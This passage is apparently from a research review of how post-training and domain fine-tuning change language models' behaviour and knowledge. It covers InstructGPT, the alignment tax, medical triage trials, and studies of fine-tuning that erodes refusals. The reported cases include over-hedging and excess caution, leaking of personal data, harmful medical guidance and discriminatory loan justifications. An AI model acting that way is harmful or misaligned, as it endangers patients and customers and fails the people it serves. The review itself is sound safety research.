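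Kumar and colleagues write that they added DPO because training on domain text and tasks does "not guarantee" responses that people prefer. This reason is sensible, but they did not test it. Their preference data was general, and their tests covered automotive knowledge and summarising, not how the model treated users before and after DPO. The exam score rose by only eight questions, which suggests that DPO taught the model very little about cars.

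Research on the internal workings of models has produced similar findings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, describes evidence from selected models that post-training changes refusals and ways of responding more readily than it changes broader knowledge and reasoning. The survey warns that this evidence does not establish that post-training affects only style.

### Safety reminders

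The objection about hidden content is much weaker when nobody trains the model. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on an experiment led by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers tested whether 20 open-weight models, whose weights are available for others to use, would obey an unsafe instruction when choosing between safe and potentially harmful actions. They used 601 clinical cases, 501 generated from templates and 100 derived from a clinical database.

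The models made a harmful choice 16.6% of the time without a reminder, and 10.1% of the time with a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. Nineteen of the 20 models improved with the reminder.

The reminder changed no weights, so the models had the same medical knowledge with or without it. Roughly two-fifths of the harmful choices disappeared with the reminder, so the models had been capable of choosing safely in those cases. The harmful choices that remained (10.1%) may include some where the model did not know which action was dangerous, which a general reminder can't fix.

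This is good evidence that behaviour can change while knowledge stays the same, but it does not show that developers have to train behaviour. Writing the desired behaviour into a prompt produced some of it without training, as it did with URIAL, the prompt that made base models act as assistants. But prompting did not make the models dependable. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, the responses fell into more than one category in about a fifth of these sets, and some sets included both safe and harmful responses. The cases were also prepared multiple-choice questions, so the percentages do not estimate how often a model would endanger patients in a hospital.

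### Imitating ChatGPT

Training can also give a model the manner of a knowledgeable assistant without the knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

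The imitation models had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. But on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions about topics covered by Wikipedia, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models did not improve on tests of broad knowledge or coding either.

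Some of the fall on Natural Questions may be misleading, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, and a model that has learned to chat may lose marks for putting the right name in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests. But their examples also show real errors. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a tidy list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but got the substance completely wrong.

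The models copied some useful behaviour. They produced less toxic text than before and learned to decline some requests much as ChatGPT does, so they picked up part of OpenAI's safety training without gaining ChatGPT's knowledge. They also copied its confident tone, which made them worse because they gave wrong answers confidently, like the assistant that tells a man with chest pain he has strained a muscle. Gudibande and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on answers beyond its knowledge can teach it to guess. A developer who trains behaviour directly therefore needs examples that match the model's knowledge, and an expert's answers may be poor examples for a model that lacks the expertise.

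The same study offers some support for the objection that fine-tuning data teaches content. When the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, its score on that test rose from 20% to 27%. The answers in these pairs were only a few words long, as the test requires, so the model may have learned the format, the facts or both.

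### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence for training behaviour directly comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 further in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves. OpenAI used these for SFT.
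2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences and express them as a score.
3. For about 31,000 prompts, the model from the first step wrote responses and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the first step's model.

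In the final comparison, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which presumably had far more knowledge. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

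In tasks such as summarising a supplied document, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its responses and InstructGPT in 21%. These tasks require little knowledge of the world, so the improvement was mostly in conduct. The imitation study gives reason to wonder whether the contractors were rewarding style, but this result is harder to explain that way. On TruthfulQA, which depends more on knowledge, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people had preferred to a much larger GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

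Training on many tasks was a poor substitute for examples of what users wanted. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models did slightly worse than the model from the first step of InstructGPT's training, which had learned from only 13,000 prompts.

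Ouyang and colleagues point out that the public collections concentrate on tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT had the advantage of training and test prompts from the same source, so its result shows the value of training on the right requests as much as the value of human preferences. Google tuned Flan-PaLM on tasks similar to FLAN's, which may help explain why it did well on exams and poorly on consumers' questions.

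InstructGPT's faults also reflected its training. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome and then listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect it hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described the theories of unnamed experts. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

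InstructGPT rarely refused harmful requests, because OpenAI had prioritised helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work. When told to be respectful, the model produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when told to be toxic it was much more toxic, because it had learned to follow harmful instructions as well as harmless ones.

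However, not every behaviour needed its own examples. Over 96% of the training data was in English and very little involved code, but InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. The evidence is a handful of examples rather than a measurement. It suggests that a developer need not demonstrate good behaviour on every topic, but the sock question shows some gaps remain.

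### The alignment tax

Training InstructGPT to behave better also made it worse at some tasks. After reinforcement learning, it scored lower than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and worry that it gives people a reason to use more capable models that behave worse. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores:

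Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training, and θ_safe is the model afterwards. A positive result means the model has lost capability.

OpenAI reduced the alignment tax by also training the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data while PPO adjusted its weights to earn higher rewards. This was meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Scores fell less on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 at choosing the right ending for a passage, but it still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. The contractors liked its responses about as much as before. OpenAI also tried increasing the penalty for moving away from the model produced in the first step, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

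More recent models can suffer the same kind of loss. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on human judgements of helpfulness raised its alignment score from 61.6 to 65.4 but lowered its average on five general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Its score for broad knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell by less than three points, while its scores for following checkable instructions and grade-school mathematics fell by almost ten and almost nine. Most of the decline was therefore in skill at carrying out tasks rather than in factual knowledge. Training on a random selection of the same data kept 84% of the alignment improvement with 39% of the average decline, though it harmed the model's coding more.

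Researchers disagree about whether such losses are avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as inevitable. It describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the safer of the two resulting models lost more general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* instead treats the tax as dependent on how developers train and test a model. The InstructGPT and Llama results favour this second position, since changing the training method or the amount of data greatly changed the size of the loss.

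Developers can also start shaping behaviour during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the pretraining data to make a model better behaved, with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. The method works alongside later behavioural training. It is still direct training, because someone has to decide what good behaviour looks like and write or generate text that encourages it.

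The alignment tax means that a single round of training can improve a model's behaviour while reducing its capability, so the two do not always rise together. It also makes them difficult to adjust independently. A hospital or law firm that trains a well-behaved assistant on its own field may see the opposite effect, with the model gaining knowledge but losing some of its good behaviour.

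## The view that domain training erodes behaviour already learned

A finished assistant has learned when to refuse a request, how to follow instructions and which information to keep private. On this view, further training on medicine or law can weaken these behaviours even if the new data is harmless, because the training changes the weights that produce them.

To test this view, researchers must measure the same model before and after adaptation, and the model must have some good behaviour to lose. Most researchers measure refusals of harmful requests, and a few measure privacy, truthfulness or consistency. Fewer check whether the model learned anything about the field.

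### Ordinary instruction data

The best-known early evidence comes from general instructions rather than a specialised field. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants of the time on public datasets that a developer might use to make a model more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that received a 5:

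| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting figures for each model vary slightly because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

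These losses occurred even though the models went through each dataset only once and the researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but going through the data more times did not always do so. The damage was consistently among the worst for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against refusing.

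The Alpaca and Dolly datasets don't teach a profession, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of domain knowledge. They do show that training on a dataset with no harmful content can weaken refusals. Both models tested are now old, but researchers ran similar comparisons in 2026 on newer models and on data from particular fields.

### Refusals after training on a field

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such losses. To demonstrate it, they made 16 adapted models from four assistants of three to eight billion parameters. They trained each one with LoRA, using the same settings and going through the data once, so that only the starting model and the dataset varied. They then averaged the refusal rates on seven benchmarks of harmful requests:

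R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₇) / 7

Safety drift is R̄ for the adapted model minus R̄ for the starting model. A negative number means that the adapted model refuses fewer harmful requests. The table gives the drift in percentage points, with a dash where the researchers did not train a model:

| Starting model | R̄ before (%) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
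| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less after training, and the Gemma model trained on mathematics did not change. The size of the drop varied widely. Training on code hardly affected Qwen but cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Training on mathematics had little effect on any model. In both Llama models, training on general instructions from Dolly reduced refusals more than training on medicine or law did, so specialised knowledge does not seem to cause the loss.

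Each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmarks sometimes gave very different results. The larger Llama trained on medicine refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench but 22.1% on AdvBench. Different scoring methods may explain part of this gap, because a language model judged the HarmBench answers, while AdvBench answers counted as refusals only if they opened with a stock phrase. An audit of 100 publicly released models also found that benchmarks gave conflicting results. However, one faulty benchmark could not explain most of these results, because even a fall from 100% to zero on it would lower the average by only 14.3 points, and 11 of the 16 models lost more than that.

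*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, by Choudhari and Singh, reports that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even on a seemingly safe subject such as customer support, where most conversations are about things like bookings and refunds. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real messages from booking support, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The models' average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits.

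They also tested whether personal data in the messages made a difference. One version of the training data had the personal data removed, another kept it, and a third kept it but swapped the roles in the conversation. Refusals declined most when the personal data was kept. The models trained on it also gave harmful responses that leaked personal data at double-digit rates. They sometimes included irrelevant sensitive details when answering philosophical questions. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

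Removing personal data therefore seems well worth doing, though it doesn't prevent the loss. Even the starting models gave strong refusals less than half the time.

### Medical models and the assistants they came from

Developers have already released many medical models, so researchers can compare these with general models instead of training their own. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on attempts to make them violate 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. The test set contained 2,345 conversations in Japanese, each with three turns, so a model could refuse at first and give in later. Two language models scored every response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Three people also scored 327 of the responses, and their scores correlated well with the language models' scores (0.80).

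Two of the medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B, were trained from Qwen3 models of the same sizes. After medical training, the average safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8B model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32B model. The larger model lost more and ended up less safe than the original 8B model.

The medical models did poorly in both Japanese and English, so the language of the test doesn't explain their low scores. Liu and colleagues counted a conversation as passed if every response scored above 2. The six medical models passed between 14% and 36% of conversations in Japanese, and between 8% and 16% in English. The conversations were deliberate attempts to break the models' defences, so the percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary patient would receive a harmful answer.

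Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, instead tested models on single questions, using 1,100 high-risk medical queries they wrote to call for a refusal, caution or redirection to safe help. GPT-5 judged the answers. Meta's assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of the queries. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family, did so for 61.2%, and 47.5% of its responses contained harmful guidance that someone could act on. However, another medical model, fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe responses to only 4.8%, so medical training does not inevitably cause a loss as large as UltraMedical's.

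The right comparison also depends on which model the developer started from. Aloe-Beta, a third medical model in the family, gave unsafe responses to 23.9% of the queries, far more than Meta's assistant. If a developer starts from the base model, there is little good behaviour for medical training to erode, and a comparison with Meta's assistant shows only that the developer's behavioural training was less effective than Meta's.

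The same doubt applies to UltraMedical. Medical training may have removed most of the assistant's caution, or the developers may have started from a model that had little. Seth and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models themselves and measuring them before and after.

### Behaviour other than refusal

Most people who contact a booking service never send it a harmful request, but they do give it personal information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) tests contextual privacy, which means sharing information only when doing so fits the context in which someone gave it. For example, an assistant scheduling a meeting should not tell the other participants that its user is seeing a doctor that morning.

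Fine-tuning on 3,000 customer-support examples lowered the contextual privacy of two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, by 17.1% and 18.9% relative to their starting levels. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on 3,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and concluded from the comparison that fine-tuning does not inherently damage privacy. They attribute the damage to data that rewards attentive, personalised help. Mathematics problems also did the least harm to refusals in the SafeTune experiments, so at least some kinds of training seem fairly safe on both measures.

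Refusal tests alone may not detect the loss of privacy, since a model could continue to refuse every request for help with a crime and still tell a customer's employer about a medical appointment. The remedy may also be different, because more examples of refusing criminal requests would not obviously teach a model which personal details to leave out of an email.

Medical training may also make a model less reliable when information conflicts. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety-related measure, including how it handled contradictions. It switched its answer in 12 cases where a DeepSeek model remained correct, compared with 8 for the original Qwen. A difference of four cases could easily be chance, but it is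 harder to dismiss because the medical version also did worse on the other measures.

### Small losses and improvements

Some comparisons have found much less damage. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three assistants with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. The training data included medical exam questions, legal cases and contracts, and financial questions and answers. Paramkusham used a form of LoRA for each adaptation and repeated it three times with different random seeds.

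To measure refusals, he sent each model 200 harmful requests without any attempt to disguise them. He also gave the models TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The table shows the averages for the two models that had safety training:

| Starting model | Field | Harmful requests not refused, before and after (%) | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | 1.5 → 11.8 | 53.1 → 46.2 |
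| Gemma-2 2B | Law | 1.5 → 2.2 | 53.1 → 52.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 1.5 → 4.3 | 53.1 → 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | 8.5 → 13.3 | 43.4 → 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 8.5 → 10.2 | 43.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 8.5 → 11.2 | 43.4 → 45.6 |

Both models refused slightly less after each of these adaptations. Paramkusham also ran a second set with misleading statements added to the training data, but the statements had no consistent effect. Over both sets, the refusal rate fell by 3.3 percentage points on average. Truthfulness fell clearly for Gemma in healthcare and finance, but rose for Llama in law and finance. The same training can therefore damage one kind of good behaviour while leaving another intact or improving it.

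The third assistant, TinyLlama, refused no requests before adaptation. Its refusal rate could not fall, so it provides no evidence about whether domain training erodes refusals.

The first version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training, but most of these apparent failures were scoring errors. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed many refusals that the model had written with a curly one. Correcting the search lowered the figure to 10.2%. Searching for phrases is still a crude measure, because it counts a rambling, unhelpful answer as a failure to refuse.

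*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* gives stronger reason to doubt that medical training always makes models less safe. It compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model planned the actions of a simulated hospital robot in response to 270 harmful instructions, and the study counted how often the responses violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

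This average combines changes in opposite directions. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than the general Gemma model at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction, but the mixed results count against the claim that medical training reliably erodes safety.

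UltraMedical's improvement is surprising, given how badly it did on Li and colleagues' questions. Much of the conflict probably comes from the starting models. Every Llama model tested as a robot controller violated the ethical principles in more than 60% of cases. Meta's Llama assistant therefore had much less good behaviour to lose in the robot test than in the medical question test, where it was unsafe only 1.6% of the time.

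UltraMedical's Llama base can't be the whole explanation, because OpenBioLLM also came from Llama and got worse at controlling the robot. Something in UltraMedical's training may have helped with this task. The health-attendant researchers take its results as a sign that developers can preserve safety during medical training if they design the training for it. Still, a developer who tested UltraMedical only as a robot controller would be badly misled about how safely it answers medical questions.

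### Whether the models gained any knowledge

A loss of refusals is enough to show that training has eroded good behaviour. But many of these studies do not measure whether the model also gained knowledge, so they cannot show that a model can gain knowledge while its behaviour gets worse.

The health-attendant study did not test medical knowledge, and the questions Li and colleagues wrote test safety rather than expertise. Choudhari and Singh's abstract gives no figure for improvement at booking support. Qi and colleagues found that their models remained capable at ordinary tasks, which is weaker than finding that they improved. Paramkusham measured how well the adapted models predicted unseen examples from each field, but considers this an imperfect guide to whether the models understand the field.

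Where researchers did test knowledge, they often found no gain. Liu and colleagues gave their models 287 questions from Japan's 2025 medical licensing exam, and the medical models generally scored lower than general models of similar size. II-Medical-8B answered only 39.0% correctly. On these figures, specialisation reduced both safety and knowledge, rather than trading one for the other.

However, the exam may understate what the medical models know. Liu and colleagues required answers in a fixed format and limited them to 2,048 tokens. II-Medical-8B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so it may have run out of tokens on some questions. Another medical reasoning model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, scored 80.3% under the same limit, but it is nine times larger.

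One of the SafeTune case studies shows a similar loss with no gain in exam performance. Seth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, slipped from 52.5% to 50.6%. The model had taken on a helpful medical persona. The consultations might also have taught it something the exam does not measure, such as which questions to ask a patient, but the researchers do not report testing this.

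*RefusalGuard* (2026) comes closer to training for the exam itself, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA with ordinary LoRA and with a method designed to protect refusals. The ordinary version scored slightly higher on medical questions than the protected version's 77.5%, but its refusals deteriorated substantially. This suggests a small trade-off between the two methods. It does not show how much either version learned beyond what the original assistant already knew.

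Jindal and colleagues' experiment with news articles is clearer evidence of such a trade-off, since Llama gained a little general knowledge but became much worse at following instructions. However, the knowledge test was not specific to news.

The second SafeTune case study had a much larger gain in domain performance. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk, and the quality score for its decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but refusals of prompts designed to make the model break fair-lending rules fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of responses that justified decisions by protected characteristics, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

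These last percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts. If there were only 24, refusals fell by two, which means little, while discriminatory responses rose from 16 to 23. The model also behaved poorly before the training, so there was little good behaviour to erode. The loan decisions may have taught it to give discriminatory reasons, in which case the training did more than weaken good behaviour. Either way, the model became better at judging loans and more likely to discriminate, while its score on the general refusal test fell by only four points.

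## Whether knowledge tests predict how a model serves its users

If better knowledge brings better behaviour, a model's score on a medical exam should predict how well it serves patients. In the most direct test so far, researchers gave members of the public access to models and recorded the users' decisions.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the University of Oxford ran with 1,298 UK adults in late 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each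 scenario.

Participants read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to it. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

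The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' answers with what they told participants:

| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario (%) | Mentions a relevant condition in conversation (%) | Chooses the right action, given the full scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
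| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Average | 94.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |

Participants who used a model were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. They named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which implies a rate of a little under half. About 43% of all responses gave the right course of action, with no significant difference between the groups.

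The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The models were also much less reliable at recommending a course of action, which matters most to a patient. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at this than the people who used it, so some of their wrong decisions may have come from the model's errors in judging urgency.

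### Where the conversations failed

For a participant to benefit, the model had to mention a relevant condition and the participant had to include it in the answer. Leaving aside participants who thought of the condition themselves:

P(participant names it) = P(model mentions it) × P(participant keeps it, given that the model mentions it)

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of cases, so they carried it into their answers at most half the time. If the models had mentioned one in 95% of conversations and participants had still done so half the time, about 47% of answers would have included one, roughly the same as in the control group, which had no model.

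The models often lacked the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

Patients often do not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, so it would be harsh to blame the participants for this. A man who thinks his dinner caused his chest pain, for example, may see no reason to mention that his arm hurts too. A model behaves badly if it offers a diagnosis without asking questions when it could have asked useful ones.

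In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot, which all used Gemini but with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four pressed for more information about the symptoms. The four were on average 27.6% more accurate, meaning that the diagnosis users later reported from a healthcare provider appeared more often among the chatbot's five suggestions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that followed a standard medical interview and those that chose their own questions. The instructions added no medical knowledge beyond, at most, a list of what to ask, so the user-led version was less accurate mostly because of how it conducted the conversation.

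However, only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis, and the study measured what the chatbot concluded rather than what the user did. It also had no comparison group without AI.

Users do not seem to mind when a model asks them questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health with an ordinary Gemini model and with a version trained to ask for context. Participants rated the second version as more helpful and better tailored to them. In separate interviews, people valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that people felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a structured assistant than after using a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations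 as more comprehensive and about equally safe. These results give developers little reason to keep models from asking questions, although people who feel better prepared may not make better decisions.

Participants in the Oxford trial also had trouble using the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

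In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians judged more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that an answer containing more medical knowledge can be less useful to the person who asked for it.

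The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the sudden headache of a brain bleed to GPT-4o in very similar words, but one got advice to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the message that got the right advice, in which the participant described "the worst headache ever" and mentioned twice that it had come on suddenly. A doctor would know to ask about the onset, because a sudden, severe one is a warning sign. Other conversations contained stranger errors, such as a recommendation to call the Australian emergency number.

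Participants caused some of the failures themselves. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely answers. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions. Another trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident", though that was partly the model's fault if it sounded equally confident when it was wrong.

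In the paper, Bean and colleagues mostly describe these problems as failures of interaction, while a summary on the Oxford researchers' website says they found the chatbots "inaccurate and inconsistent". Both descriptions are fair, but developers have much more control over the model than over the public. The model can ask about missing symptoms, give the urgent advice first and explain which of its suggestions is most likely.

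### Predicting the results from exams and simulations

Bean and colleagues checked whether a standard exam would have predicted these problems. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated across the combinations of model and scenario.

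This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and only ten concerned bleeding around the brain, so one question could move a score by 10 to 17 points. Such noise hides correlations. The trial also covered only three models, all fairly knowledgeable, so it cannot show whether users would do just as well with a model that failed the exam. It does show that a high score does not guarantee that users will do well.

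Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but they performed differently when the researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, considerably better than the real participants. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

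The simulation was also a weak guide to which scenarios were difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing an action, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. The two groups' results for naming conditions were unrelated. This is a reason for caution about HealthBench, since most of its conversations are computer-generated.

### Other users and newer models

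In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople judged how urgent a case was, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and judged again. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but did not improve with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Using ChatGPT reduced the share of cases needing only self-care that people recognised, from 16.3% to 8.1%. This excess caution would not show up in a count of missed emergencies. Even with Ada, people who started with the wrong answer and received correct advice changed to the right answer only 37% of the time.

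Users with medical training can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those who used a model diagnosed the cases correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. On one case, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The students presumably knew what information to provide and how to judge the answer. The conditions were also much less familiar than those in the Oxford trial, so the model had more to contribute. The trial does not show how much each of these factors mattered, but it does show that users can benefit from a model's knowledge.

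The three Oxford models are now old, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a newer system, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *MTDiag* (2026), which introduces a dataset of diagnostic conversations, notes that ChatGPT Health also changed its recommendations when patients played down their symptoms.

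The 51.6% figure depends heavily on how the researchers posed the questions. It comes from 64 responses to variations of four cases, and the prompt required a letter from A to D and prohibited clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues retested the basic version of each case on six newer models, but not on ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models underestimated urgency in 16.7% of responses.

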